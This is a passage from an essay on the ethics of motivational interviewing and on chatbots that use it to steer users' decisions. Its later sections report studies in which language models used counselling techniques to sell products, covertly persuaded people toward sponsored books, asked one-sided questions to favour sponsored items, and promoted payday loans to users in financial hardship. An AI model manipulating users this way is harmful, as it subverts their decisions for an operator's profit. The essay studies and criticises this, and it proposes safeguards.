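A decision to quit could still weaken craving over time, because craving is partly learned. If Owen smokes on every break, the break itself starts to trigger the urge. If he gets through enough breaks without a cigarette, the break should lose some of that power. Cue-exposure treatment does this deliberately by repeatedly exposing drinkers to reminders of alcohol while they don't drink. *Cognitive Neuroscience Approaches to Understanding Behavior Change in Alcohol Use Disorder Treatments* describes a study in which nine such sessions, added to supportive care, reduced the brain's response to alcohol cues more than supportive care alone. MI might have a similar effect indirectly, if it gets people to stop.

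Stopping may also change people's judgement. In a study in the abstract book of CPDD (2022), an American scientific society for research on drug problems, researchers offered adolescents who were not seeking treatment rewards for going 30 days without cannabis. Afterwards, 66 of the 108 said they wanted to cut down or give up. This supports the idea only if fewer of them wanted to beforehand.

If craving fades at all, it could take months. Li, Zhang and colleagues cite research in which craving among people who had given up alcohol grew with time and peaked at around 60 days. Follow-ups of a week or two months would then miss the decline, and might even measure craving at its worst. Long-established habits are another obstacle. *Multimodal neuroimaging of alcohol use*, a review, links chronic drinking to a shift from brain circuits for reward towards circuits for habit. If Owen smokes automatically,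 deciding that cigarettes aren't worth it may do little until he also changes what he does on his breaks.

The study planned in *A cognitive neuroscience approach to understanding mechanisms of heavy drinking* would provide some of the missing evidence. Researchers will scan problem drinkers before and after eight weeks of either MI or trying to change on their own. They will measure how strongly alcohol cues affect the drinkers and how well the drinkers can regulate their craving. This would help show whether people who drink less have a weaker urge or better control over an equally strong one.

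Researchers would need to follow people for longer, probably at least a year, to test whether a chatbot's effect on judgement later weakens craving. They could randomly assign smokers to an MI chatbot or to an equally long conversation without MI, and measure all five kinds of wanting less at regular intervals. They could also use phone prompts to measure craving when people usually smoke. They would have to keep measuring people who relapsed, because successful quitters may be the people whose cravings were weakest, and following only them would make craving seem to fade more than it did.

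If people's judgement changed first, then their smoking, and their craving only months later, the results would fit the hopeful view. A third group, paid to stop smoking, would help to show what the interview contributed. If craving faded just as much among people who quit for the money, the decline would be due to not smoking, and the interview would have helped only by getting people to stop.

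## Whether drawing out one side of a person's mind is manipulation

Even if an interview changes only a decision, the person may have grounds for complaint, because the counsellor helped to choose which of his reasons were discussed. Miller addressed the charge of manipulation in 1994, in the third of his articles titled *Motivational Interviewing*, which is about the ethics of motivational intervention. He writes that the difficulty arises when a therapist sees a problem and the client doesn't. The therapist's possible responses range from doing nothing to using force, and Miller presents MI as a middle way between the two.

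Miller argues that people who call motivational interviewing (MI) manipulative are both describing and condemning it. He says they might mean that MI changes behaviour effectively, that it does so in people who haven't asked for change, or that it works through processes those people don't immediately notice. Effectiveness alone is hardly a fault, since a clear leaflet that got people to quit smoking would be effective too. Approaching people who haven't asked can be an intrusion, but doctors do it whenever they bring up a patient's weight. Hidden processes are more troubling, because people can't guard against an influence they haven't noticed.

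The middle way between passivity and coercion is a good answer to the charge of coercion. It does less to answer the charge of manipulation, because a person can manipulate others without being passive or coercive, as a con man does.

Jacqueline Withers responded in *Motivational Interviewing: A Special Ethical Dilemma?* (1995). She questioned whether MI raises any ethical issue that other therapies don't, and suggested separating a therapy's goals from its methods. A second comment, Seager's *Healing psychology's own motivational conflicts* (1995), criticized Miller's methods. Miller replied in *The ethics of motivational interviewing revisited* (1995) that a method is hard to judge apart from its goals and setting.

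Withers's distinction is more useful than this reply suggests. If a counsellor got Owen to stop smoking by showing him someone else's chest scan, the means would be wrong even though the goal was good. But Miller also said that a better understanding of how MI works would help with the ethical questions, and that has become more important since.

Miller and Rollnick, the founders of motivational interviewing, don't quite agree on whether steering conflicts with autonomy. In *Understanding Motivational Interviewing*, an undated set of questions and answers, one of them, evidently Miller, sees no conflict, because change talk consists of the person's own motives and ideas. The other, evidently Rollnick, says the tension "is for real". He imagines a woman addicted to heroin who supports herself through prostitution and loves her daughter. He would ask her permission before giving advice, stress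 that the choice was hers, and respect what she decided.

Miller's argument is too hasty. A publisher who quotes only the three kind sentences from a hostile review uses the reviewer's own words but still misrepresents him. A client is harder to mislead than the publisher's readers because she knows what else she thinks. But after an hour spent mostly on one side, she may give the other side too little weight.

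### The argument from selective evoking

In *Ten Things that Motivational Interviewing Is Not*, Miller and Rollnick (2009) deny that MI is a way of tricking people. They also describe the counsellor as "selectively eliciting and reinforcing the client's own arguments and motivations for change". The legal scholar Isra Black and two co-authors have based a careful objection to MI on that selectiveness.

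Black and Helgason (2018), in *Using motivational interviewing to facilitate death talk in end-of-life care*, consider whether counsellors may use MI to encourage dying patients to tell their families how ill they are. Relatives who feel unprepared for a death are more likely to suffer depression and anxiety afterwards, so the goal is a kind one. Black and Forsberg (2020), in *Ethical challenges in the Applications of Motivational Interviewing in HIV Care*, apply the same reasoning to people who have HIV or are at risk of it. Laid out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

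1. An ambivalent person has reasons on both sides, and some of the reasons against changing may be good ones.
2. The counsellor asks about the reasons for changing, reflects them and sums them up, and avoids drawing out the reasons against.
3. The reasons that get less attention may then count for less in the decision than they should, however good they are.
4. This can happen even if the remarks that the counsellor reinforces don't express anything the person cares about deeply.
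5. A successful interview may therefore end in a decision that the person has not adequately deliberated.
6. Deliberately influencing people by subverting their powers of decision is manipulation, so MI can be manipulative.

The last step uses the political theorist T. M. Wilkinson's definition of manipulation as infringing people's autonomy by "subverting and insulting their decision-making powers". The argument involves no lies or threats. Black and Forsberg assume a competent counsellor, since a clumsy one would have less influence to misuse.

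Experiments have shown that counsellors affect how much change talk their clients produce. *Motivational interviewing and the reframing of identity* (Maagaard and Nielsen, 2025) traces, remark by remark, how therapists select what to draw out in the first sessions of three Danes with alcohol problems. The therapists met or nearly met the usual standards for good MI, so these are not examples of malpractice.

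A woman referred to as Olive says that she will never drink so much again, then adds that other people have probably said the same. Her therapist replies that Olive has firmly decided things must be different. Olive's doubt was sensible, and exploring it might have helped her prepare for a relapse. Earlier, the therapist had spoken for her in the first person, as a mother with a sweet daughter "who I really want to be a good mother for", and Olive had simply agreed.

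Niklas, a retired factory worker, resists more. He keeps saying how much he loves snaps. His therapist acknowledges this once, in a double-sided reflection, but otherwise keeps returning to his ability to stop and the person he wants to be. Eventually he tells her that what she says is "both right and wrong", and that he misses the snaps badly.

Maagaard and Nielsen chose these sessions from ten transcripts for their variety, so the sessions can't show how often therapists do this. Niklas noticed the slant and corrected it. Olive mostly said yes, which could mean that the therapist had understood her or that she had stopped checking.

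### Whether the person's own values set a limit

Miller and Rollnick reply, in a passage Black and Helgason quote, that "there is no basis for MI to work" when a change fits nothing that the client values or is aiming for. If they are right, a counsellor can steer a client with a clear conscience, because the method will fail whenever it should. For example, no counsellor could use it to talk a dying patient into telling his family when, deep down, he doesn't want to.

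Black and Forsberg find it implausible that motivational interviewing (MI) works only on people whose values already favour the change. They think that reinforcing any remark may influence what people do, even if the remark has little to do with their core values. MI often fails, as it would if it worked only on people with such values, but Black and Helgason point out that even if some people were not manipulated, others may have been. A counsellor usually can't check whether a client was manipulated, because she would have to know the client's values before the interview began.

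The reply is also weak because ambivalent people see reasons on both sides, so changing and not changing are each consistent with some of their values. Suppose a dying man hasn't spoken to his brother for years. He would like to make peace, but he also remembers why he broke off contact. A counsellor who drew out his wish for peace might lead him to phone, while one who drew out his reasons for breaking off contact might lead him not to. Either could say afterwards that she had only helped him act on his values.

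Lisa Forsberg has since joined Miller in answering other criticisms of the method. In 2025 they said they planned a further article on the ethical criticisms.

### Evoking compared with weighing both sides

If the objection is right, evoking and an even-handed conversation should lead similar people to different decisions. Counselling with neutrality often uses a version of an exercise that Benjamin Franklin recommended to Joseph Priestley in 1772. Franklin listed reasons for and against in two columns over several days, then crossed out those that balanced each other. Counsellors call their version a decisional balance, and usually fill in four boxes with the good and bad points of changing and of staying the same. In this exercise, Nadia's remark that shopping was the only nice part of her evening would get as much time, and as many follow-up questions, as the unopened letters from the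 bank.

Black and Helgason quote Miller and Rose's view that exploring both sides equally with ambivalent clients would "impede rather than promote change". *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown* summarises one of the better tests, a trial with 509 heavy-drinking American students. Researchers randomly assigned the students to a brief motivational session, the same session with a decisional balance exercise added, or an assessment alone. A month later, the plain session had reduced drinking more than the assessment alone, but the session with the added exercise had not. The researchers suspected that the exercise had reminded students of what they liked about drinking. The trial doesn't quite prove that the two sessions differed, because one result can reach statistical significance while a similar one narrowly misses it.

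In a smaller trial in the same review, 131 students did a decisional balance in conversation or in writing, or only completed an assessment. Six months later, drinking did not differ significantly among the three groups.

Nenkov and Gollwitzer found a similar effect outside counselling in four experiments, in which people went over the good and bad consequences of pursuing one of their own goals. Undecided people became less committed to the goal, while those who had already decided became more committed. In the last experiment, these shifts in commitment predicted how much people later did to pursue the goal.

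A counsellor's choice between evoking and weighing therefore probably affects what some clients decide. Random assignment should make the two groups' values similar on average, so values alone can't explain a difference between the groups. But it doesn't follow that evoking is the method that distorts decisions. In *Motivational interviewing and the decisional balance procedure for cessation induction in smokers*, Krigel, Grobe and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 82 college smokers who had no intention of quitting to either an MI-style decisional balance or health education. The smokers' ratings of the advantages of smoking rose after the decisional balance and fell after the education. The difference was about 0.5 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 1.

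Neither group had an interview based on evoking, so the trial doesn't compare the two ways of handling ambivalence. The groups did not differ in how much they smoked or how many tried to quit. But the trial does suggest that a counsellor who is neutral about the outcome can still make smoking look more attractive by asking evenly about both sides.

This makes it harder to say what an undistorted decision would be. If a smoker has thought about the pleasure of smoking on every break for 20 years, an hour spent on the reasons to quit may correct an imbalance. But if his wife lists the harms every evening, the same hour could make an imbalance worse. A counsellor can't tell which she is doing unless she has heard both sides before she starts to steer him.

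The small average effects in trials of human counsellors also suggest that steering rarely determines what a person decides. That limits the harm but does not justify steering in principle, because people can object to an attempt to manipulate them even when it fails.

### When to steer and when to stay neutral

Miller says in *Equipoise and Equanimity in Motivational Interviewing* that neutrality should be a conscious choice, and that it takes as much deliberate attention to the client's words as steering does. Counsellors can stay neutral even when they have an opinion. In the questions and answers with Miller and Rollnick, one of the founders, evidently Miller, says he would ordinarily be neutral with someone deciding whether to leave a violent partner, though he admits the urge to say "Get out!!" can be powerful.

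Black and Forsberg argue that the attitudes MI requires of a counsellor don't determine which stance is right. A compassionate counsellor won't have selfish aims but can still be honestly mistaken. A cancer specialist may sincerely believe that another round of chemotherapy is best for a patient who has good reasons to refuse it. If the specialist is right about the medical benefit, compassion and respect for autonomy conflict. Counsellors therefore have to look at the particular decision, as Black and Forsberg do for HIV.

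| Decision | Stance they favour | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Taking medicine to prevent infection | Steer towards it | It benefits most people who take it, and others too |
| Taking HIV treatment regularly | Usually steer towards it | It protects the patient and others, though some patients may first need to decide whether to take it at all |
| Telling sexual partners, or people who share needles | Steer towards it | Other people could be infected |
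| Telling family and friends who are not at risk | Stay neutral | They may offer support, or respond with rejection or violence |
| Telling loved ones that one is dying | Stay neutral, if the counsellor has the skill | Whether it is good for the patient depends on his wishes and circumstances |

They accept some risk of manipulation for the medicines because the benefits are large. They don't claim that a good goal stops something from being manipulation, and they want people to discuss openly when manipulation is justified. Their case is strongest where someone else could catch the virus. It is weaker for a competent adult who would rather not take a daily pill, since a benefit to him doesn't justify weakening his deliberation. Most cases of smoking, eating and shopping are closer to his.

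Neutrality may also be harder to practise than steering, and Black and Helgason suggest that mistakes in it are more serious. A counsellor who promises to be neutral but leans without noticing has misled the client. They conclude that open steering, with the client's consent, may sometimes be the better choice, though they aren't certain that consent would make any manipulation acceptable. They also note that even a neutral counsellor may steer people towards making a decision, a goal some dying patients may not share.

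The argument that balance is hard to maintain is weaker for software. A chatbot could count its questions and reflections on each side and correct an imbalance during the conversation. Equal counts wouldn't rule out every slant, since the chatbot could still favor one side by putting it last in a summary, but developers could test for that too.

### What autonomy requires

Philosophers disagree about what makes a choice a person's own, and MI looks better on some accounts than on others. On one family of views, which draws on Frankfurt's work on second-order desires, it depends on whether the person endorses their motives on reflection. Many successful interviews respect autonomy on these views. If Nadia is glad a month later that she took her card details off her phone, and wants to act on her wish to save next time too, the choice was hers. An interview fails this test if the client agrees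 to a plan in order to please the counsellor and disowns it on the way home.

An interview may produce the endorsement by which we judge it. Olive's therapist told her that she had firmly decided, and if a researcher had asked her right afterwards, she might have said so too. It would be fairer to ask her some weeks later, once she had also talked through what she liked about drinking. In the Hong Kong trial of nurses' messages, the extra intention to quit was no longer detectable six months after the messages stopped. People's resolve often fades even when no one has manipulated them, but a conviction that depended on the counsellor would fade in the same way.

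The philosopher John Christman thinks that endorsing a desire now is not enough to make it one's own, because skilful conditioning could produce the endorsement. Roughly, he counts a desire as a person's own if she did not resist the process that formed it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to that process, provided nothing kept her from reflecting on it clearly. If someone went through the transcript with Nadia and explained why the counsellor asked about a 2 and not a 9, she might not object, since she had come for this help with her debt.

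A counsellor who withholds the goal is much harder to defend on Christman's account. Suppose one of the Hong Kong smokers learned only afterwards that his talks with the nurse about exercise were meant to lead to quitting. He could reasonably resent this, even if he was glad to have quit. Being glad would also make the test harder to apply, because people forgive a lot in a process that gave them what they now want.

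On other accounts, including Wilkinson's, whether an influence is manipulative depends on what it does to deliberation. A counsellor using MI doesn't bypass deliberation, as a hypnotist might, because the client has to think of reasons, put them into words and make a decision. Whether the counsellor subverts deliberation is less clear. A barrister also presents only one side, but everyone in court knows whom she represents, and the other side has a barrister too. In MI nobody speaks for the other side unless the client does. The client also makes the case for change herself, so she may not recognise it as advocacy.

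How serious this is depends on why talking changes people, so Miller was right in 1995 to ask for a better understanding of the method. Suppose Nadia changes because the interview made her think about the bank's letters, which she had been avoiding. Her deliberation has then improved, at least about that side of the question. But if self-perception theory is right, she is treating her words as evidence of her attitude while overlooking the counsellor's part in producing them, and the counsellor's restraint makes that part easier to overlook. If MI works this way, it relies partly on a mistake, and the charge of subversion is fair.

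The evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. In the dismantling trial, evoking had no detectable effect on drinking, so it may seldom change what people do through either mechanism.

A counsellor could protect the client's deliberation by asking her for the best argument against changing. Judging by studies of decisional balance, this would probably make MI less effective with undecided clients. As a compromise, the counsellor could ask after the client has announced a decision but before she acts on it. If Nenkov and Gollwitzer's results carry over to counselling, the question should make a client who really has decided more committed. If her commitment weakens instead, she had probably not finished deciding, which the counsellor should want to know.

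### If the counsellor explained the method

Black and Helgason would allow steering only if the counsellor is open about both aims and methods. Being open about aims is often easy. In Miller and Rollnick's answers, one of the founders remarks that people who walk into a stop-smoking clinic know what the staff want. To be open about methods as well, the counsellor might tell Nadia, "I'll ask more about your reasons for cutting down than your reasons for carrying on, because talking about them may make you more likely to do it."

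If MI works by getting people to think about things they have neglected, telling Nadia why the counsellor asks certain questions should barely reduce its effect. Her debt is just as large once she knows why the counsellor asked about it. If MI works through self-perception, the explanation should weaken the effect, because she would have reason to discount what she hears herself say. She might also react against the plan, or trust the counsellor more for having told her. An experiment on disclosure would therefore help to show how the method works as well as whether it is fair.

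The chatbot trials by He and colleagues and by Bak and colleagues don't answer this question, because they varied how the chatbots talked, not how much users knew about why the chatbots asked what they did. Users could work out that a smoking or diet chatbot was meant to get them to change without knowing why it asked more for one side's reasons than the other's.

A chatbot would make the experiment fairly easy to run. Researchers could randomly assign users to see the explanation at the start or not, hold the same kind of interview with everyone, and measure what people did afterwards. If the explanation halved MI's average effect against weak comparisons, from 0.28 to 0.14 standard deviations, the researchers would need about 800 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the reduction.

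The researchers should also show everyone the explanation at the end, and ask whether they still stand by their decision and whether they mind how the chatbot led them to it. The answers would bear directly on endorsement and on Christman's test. People who had changed their behaviour might be too forgiving of the chatbot, so the researchers would also need to ask those who hadn't.

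## Who chooses the goal when a chatbot conducts the interview

A user who understands how a chatbot is steering her may still object to the goal. A counsellor can't start evoking without a target behaviour, because the target determines which remarks count as change talk. If the target is to buy less, Nadia is arguing against change when she says that shopping is the only nice part of her evening. If the target were to buy more, the same remark would be change talk, and a counsellor would ask her for an example and save it for the end of the summary. If the counsellor then used the readiness ruler and asked why her wish for a new coat was a 6 and not a 2, Nadia would list the coat's attractions. These skills work for either target, so a counsellor can't use them to decide which one is right.

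In a clinic, the counsellor and the client choose the goal together. A doctor may want to discuss cigarettes with a man who came in about a cough, but agree to talk about his sleep instead if he prefers. With a chatbot, the developers have usually chosen the goal before the user arrives. The title of the MIBot paper, as cited by Zhu and colleagues, describes a chatbot "for moving smokers towards the decision to quit". Aimi reads its goal from a document that its developers wrote. This matters little when someone signs up for a quitting chatbot, since the goal is in the name, but users of a general assistant get no such notice.

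Developers also decide how much discomfort the goal justifies. Bak and colleagues designed their diet chatbot to bring out people's distress about eating in ways that conflict with their values. The human counsellors they compared it with mostly talked about the healthier person a client could become.

### The diamond seller

The founders of MI, Miller and Rollnick, do rule out selling as a goal. A member of the international network of MI trainers once sent them a job advertisement from a diamond company that wanted a motivational interviewer to help it work out how to get people to buy. They replied in *Non-Ethical Practice of MI* that the method is "never to be used with the intention of selling products", or to get people to do something that benefits the provider. They had developed it for helpers whose main concern is the client's wellbeing.

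The second part of this rule makes more sense as a rule about why the counsellor favours the goal. Read literally, it would stop a private clinic from encouraging patients to finish a course of treatment that they pay for. The counsellor should instead be able to say that she would favour the goal even if she gained nothing. A good private clinic passes this test, unlike a diamond seller. But a counsellor can pass it and still be wrong about what is good for her client, so the rule excludes some goals without determining which of the rest to pursue.

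Nobody enforces the rule, because anyone may use and adapt MI. The marketing website CustomerThink says it is "no great leap" from counselling problem drinkers to holding a sales conversation, and recommends an acronym that Rollnick devised for health workers.

Kong and Moon (2025), in *When LLM Therapists Become Salespeople*, tested whether language models would follow the ethics of motivational interviewing (MI). They asked five models to use MI to sell things and collected 150 replies, half about ordinary products and half about harmful ones. They then repeated the requests with a prompt that made the models consider the purpose and ethics of MI before answering.

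| Replies that refused | Ordinary products | Harmful products |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 0 of 75 | 62 of 75 |
| With the prompt about purpose and ethics | 33 of 75 | 74 of 75 |

Without the prompt, the models seem to have judged the product and ignored the use of the method. They usually refused to help sell something dangerous, as general safety training would lead them to, but never objected to using a counselling technique on a customer. By the founders' rule, the models should have refused all 150 requests. The prompt helped considerably, but the models still complied in more than half of their replies about ordinary products. The prompt is also a weak protection because the operator (the company that runs the chatbot) would have to add it, and an operator who wants to sell has no reason to.

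### Newer models and one-sided questions

Kong and Moon's models are now old, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of their test on the models of late 2026. But newer models do comply with similar requests. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep, using either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had secretly picked a random fifth of the books as "sponsored", so people choosing blindly would have picked a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

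| How the shop promoted sponsored books | People who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked them near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% |
| The same chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people without their noticing | 40.7% |

The results were similar for all five models. Fewer than one in four people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias. The warning and labels made no statistically significant difference, although given the standard errors, they could have reduced sponsored choices by up to 12 percentage points.

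These chatbots argued for the books, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a salesperson used evoking. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) comes closer to testing that, though only with simulated shoppers. In each of 40 cases, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol asked a shopper one question about two products. The shopper answered honestly, and a second program, which didn't know who the sponsor was, recommended a product based on the answer.

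In one example, the sponsored headphones are more comfortable, the rival pair is better on another feature, and the two have equal battery life. The questioner asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" and never asks about the other feature. A shopper who cares most about that feature, and a little about comfort, truthfully answers "wearing comfort" and gets the sponsored pair.

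When Li told the model to ask questions of this kind, 70 per cent of shoppers ended up with the sponsored product, compared with 40 per cent after neutral questions. Twelve of the 40 shoppers got a product that suited their purposes less well than the one they would otherwise have had, and none got a better one. A milder instruction, which mentioned that the platform profited from one product but told the model to stay helpful, had no effect. Li designed the harmful instruction as a stress test and doesn't suggest that real shops use it.

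The experiment undermines a common defence of evoking reasons, that they are the person's own. Li had another model check a sample of 20 conversations with one-sided questions. It judged every recommendation consistent with what the shopper had said, but it also judged that in all 20 the question had failed to cover the real trade-off. Auditors of an MI chatbot should therefore check what it asks as well as whether it reflects the answers faithfully.

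This also limits what companies' promises about advertising can achieve. OpenAI and Microsoft say that sponsored content should stay separate from their chatbots' ordinary answers and not influence them, according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026). In Li's test, the sponsor got what it wanted through the question, without influencing the recommender.

### Three people with the same shopping assistant

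Suppose a shopping assistant can help people find things to buy and also conduct an MI conversation about buying less. Nadia asks it to help her buy fewer clothes. Marek is looking at his third racing bike and types, "I'd love it, but I felt stupid after the last one." Grace buys wool every week, can easily afford it, and says it makes her happy.

Nadia has named the target herself, so the assistant may steer her towards it. It should first ask whether she has already made up her mind, in which case she may only need a plan. It should also keep to what she asked for. Her request doesn't cover her takeaways, and by "fewer" she may mean one parcel a week, not none. The assistant should ask before making suggestions. The University at Buffalo's handout *MI Four Tasks* (2024) advises practitioners to ask permission before offering information or resources, and to find out first how the person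 thinks the goal could be reached.

Marek's case is harder because he has voiced a regret but hasn't asked for help with it. His remark gives the assistant a reason to raise the subject, but not to start evoking. It could write, "You said you felt stupid after the last one. Would you like to talk about that, or carry on comparing bikes?" If he says he buys too many bikes and wants to stop, he has named a target and is in Nadia's position. If he only wants to work out whether to buy this one, the assistant should counsel with neutrality by asking as much about the rides he is looking forward to as about the last bike, and letting him sum up.

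Black and Forsberg's best reason for steering people with HIV was that someone else could catch the virus. Nobody else is at risk if Marek buys the bike, and whether it is worth the money depends on things he knows better than the assistant. The developers would have to accept that he may buy it. In Krigel and colleagues' trial, an even-handed exercise made smoking look more attractive to students, and a similar exercise could make the bike look more attractive to Marek.

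Grace gives the assistant no motivation to build on. Swanson and Puder, in *Motivational Interviewing with William Miller*, note that MI doesn't instil motivation. I doubt this is enough to protect contented people, because a patient interviewer could probably get almost anyone to admit a small regret, perhaps about cupboard space, and then ask for an example of it. Protecting them requires a rule about when the interview may begin.

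The method would allow the assistant to ask Grace once whether she would like to see what she has spent this year. If she says no, it should drop the subject. The assistant needs a reason to ask even once. A doctor can justify asking about smoking by the harm it can do to the patient's lungs. An unpaid rent bill that Grace had mentioned would be a comparable reason, but the developers' opinion that people own too much wool would not.

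The assistant can't reliably use purchases to tell these three people apart, because Marek and Grace may spend the same amount equally often. It has to ask them. But the shop is tempted to use Marek's "I'd love it" to sell to him. An assistant designed to make the sale could ask what he would love about it and never mention the last bike.

### One target for millions of people

A human counsellor who chooses poor goals affects her own clients, and other counsellors may choose better ones, but a chatbot applies one choice to everyone. Suppose ten million people talk to it and it changes the decision of one in every hundred, or 100,000 people. If the goal is wrong for a fifth of users, and they are as easily influenced as the rest, the chatbot has moved 20,000 people in the wrong direction. A one-in-a-hundred effect would be hard to notice in any single conversation.

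A chatbot also has an advantage over ten thousand counsellors whose private aims nobody can inspect, because anyone with access to its instructions can read its goal. Developers could publish that goal, and before the chatbot's release, researchers could check how it treats people like Nadia, Marek and Grace.

Memory can also help or harm. If the assistant remembers that Nadia wants to save for her daughter, it can remind her one evening when she is about to spend £200, and she may be glad. It could also bring up her words after she has changed her mind, as if she owed it an explanation. For Grace, forgetting would be worse, because an assistant that didn't remember her refusal would ask her again every week. The assistant needs to keep the current goal and any refusal. It has much less need for a record of everything users have said they regret, which would be very valuable to an advertiser.

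A chatbot's operator can profit when users change a habit or when they keep it. An insurer saves money if its customers stop smoking, while a subscription app for people who overspend earns more if they keep needing it. The insurer's interest doesn't make quitting the wrong goal, since the customers may well want to quit, but it is a reason to let them choose the goal.

A target can also be wrong because the person's circumstances, not their motivation, prevent the change. In *Target behaviour?*, Smith and Kyriacou (2025) make this criticism of MI in British social work with families, drawing partly on one author's study of her own practice. They argue that MI assumes people are free to change, and that when poverty restricts a family's choices, using MI risks making the family responsible for conditions it didn't create. They want social workers to use MI more critically, not to abandon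 it.

Suppose Nadia's wages run out a week before the end of each month and she has been buying her daughter's school clothes on credit. When she rates her confidence in clearing the debt at 3, that may be an accurate forecast. Asking why she didn't say 0 would get her talking about her strengths, but she needs debt advice or more money. *Beyond Technique*, a CareKnowledge webinar with both authors, covers how practitioners can tell a lack of motivation from a lack of capacity or opportunity. A chatbot could start by asking, "If you were determined to do this, what would still get in the way?" But a social worker who hears the answer may be able to apply for a grant, whereas most chatbots could only keep talking. Because chatbot conversations are so cheap, a public body might be tempted to offer them instead of the grant.

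Operators can also use chatbots to sell to people in hardship. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) told twelve language models to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans, and then had a simulated user describe serious money trouble. Ten open models promoted the loans in 958 of 1,000 replies, and two older OpenAI models did so in all 200. The researchers counted any reply that named a lender or this type of loan, but very few of the counted replies they sampled were warnings against the loans. With one instruction, an operator could make Nadia's assistant suggest a payday loan when she says she is worried about debt.

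### What the law covers

The European Union's AI Act has prohibited some manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies only to systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to a degree that seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to one they otherwise wouldn't have made. The techniques must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban can apply even if the operator intended none of this. A second prohibition covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social and economic situation where significant harm is likely.

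The European Commission's guidelines on these prohibitions give an example much like the diamond seller. A chatbot that offers mental health support to people with cognitive disabilities would be illegal if it exploited their limitations to get them to buy expensive medical products. Another example is an algorithm that targets people in poor postcodes with advertisements for predatory loans. The guidelines are not binding, as Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory points out.

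Most misuse of MI would probably fall short of this. If an assistant used one-sided questions to sell Marek a bike he could afford, it would be hard to show significant harm. Driving Nadia deeper into debt might count as significant harm, especially since the guidelines take account of cumulative effects and the person's vulnerability. A chatbot that covertly nudged Grace into buying less wool would almost certainly be legal under these provisions, even though it ignored her wishes completely.

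EU consumer law sets a lower bar, because it can be enough that an unfair practice is likely to influence an average customer's decision to buy. On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the main directive in this area. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would add nearly 20 new obligations, but the European Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on it. The proposal covers manipulative design, addictive features and AI agents that act for people. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes much of it but says it still relies too much on users to protect themselves.

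American states have mostly regulated who may provide therapy. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. A survey published by an app company, *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), leaves out Colorado and Maine and adds Utah, which allows such chatbots but regulates them. Laws described as bans differ considerably. Tennessee's, according to Moen, only forbids advertising an AI system as a qualified mental health professional.

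Illinois is much stricter. Its *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars anyone from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, and bars professionals from letting AI communicate therapeutically with their clients. The fine is up to $10,000 for each violation. The Act defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve mental or behavioural health, which could easily include an MI chatbot for smokers. But it exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, so how a developer describes a chatbot may matter as much as what the chatbot does.

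Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) deals more directly with commercial interest. It requires a mental health chatbot to label advertisements and disclose any sponsorship. The chatbot's supplier may not use what people type to choose or tailor the products it advertises to them, which would protect Nadia's confessions. The supplier may still use what they type to decide when to advertise the chatbot itself. The law applies only to generative chatbots that people could reasonably expect to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, so it would not cover an ordinary shopping assistant.

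None of these laws requires the user to have chosen the goal. A chatbot could be illegal in Illinois even if its users picked its goal themselves, and a shopping assistant with a goal that its users would reject could be legal in both Illinois and Utah.

### Safeguards

Developers could go further than the law requires. Their chatbot could have the user name the goal, tell her how it will steer her, stop when she refuses, offer a neutral conversation, and later ask whether she stands by the change. A neutral mode is useful even when the user has to request it. Maier and colleagues also told their models that certain airlines were sponsors, then had them recommend flights. The ten open models recommended a sponsored flight, at about twice the price of the alternative, 47 per cent of the time. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the figure fell to 1 per cent. But users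 have to know to ask, and Marek may not suspect that he needs to.

Salvi and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of what a later review might show. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and about 35 per cent kept the book. The researchers then revealed which books they had promoted and offered the swap again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points among people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot, compared with 1 point among those who had used the search engine. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the warning and labels, which suggests that the review revealed some regret that disclosure hadn't prevented.

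Most people kept their choice, but this is weak evidence that the persuasion was harmless. The sponsored books were no worse on average than the others, and a free book matters little compared with a debt or a habit. Some people may also have taken the dollar out of annoyance. Users should review an MI conversation weeks later, after they have lived with the change, and should be able to alter or cancel the goal as easily as they set it.

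| Safeguard | Does it come from the method? | Has anyone tested it in a chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| The user names the goal | Yes. The counsellor and client agree on a focus, and nothing is a goal until the client says so. | Not directly. Aimi can follow a user who changes her goal, but no known trial has compared chosen goals with preset ones. |
| The chatbot discloses its steering | Partly. Some practitioners declare their aim, but explaining the techniques is a demand from critics. | Only for selling. Salvi and colleagues found no significant effect of a warning and labels. |
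| A refusal ends the attempt | Yes, if the refusal is a settled decision and not a passing doubt. | No. MIBot checks whether a user wants to end the conversation, which is different from dropping the goal. |
| A neutral mode exists | Yes, as counselling with neutrality, which some theorists place outside MI. | Partly. Maier and colleagues tested neutral comparisons of products with simulated users, and older French adults did well with a non-directive virtual character. |
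| The user reviews the change later | Not as a set step, though a counsellor may ask at the next session. | Only for selling, and only minutes afterwards, by Salvi and colleagues. |
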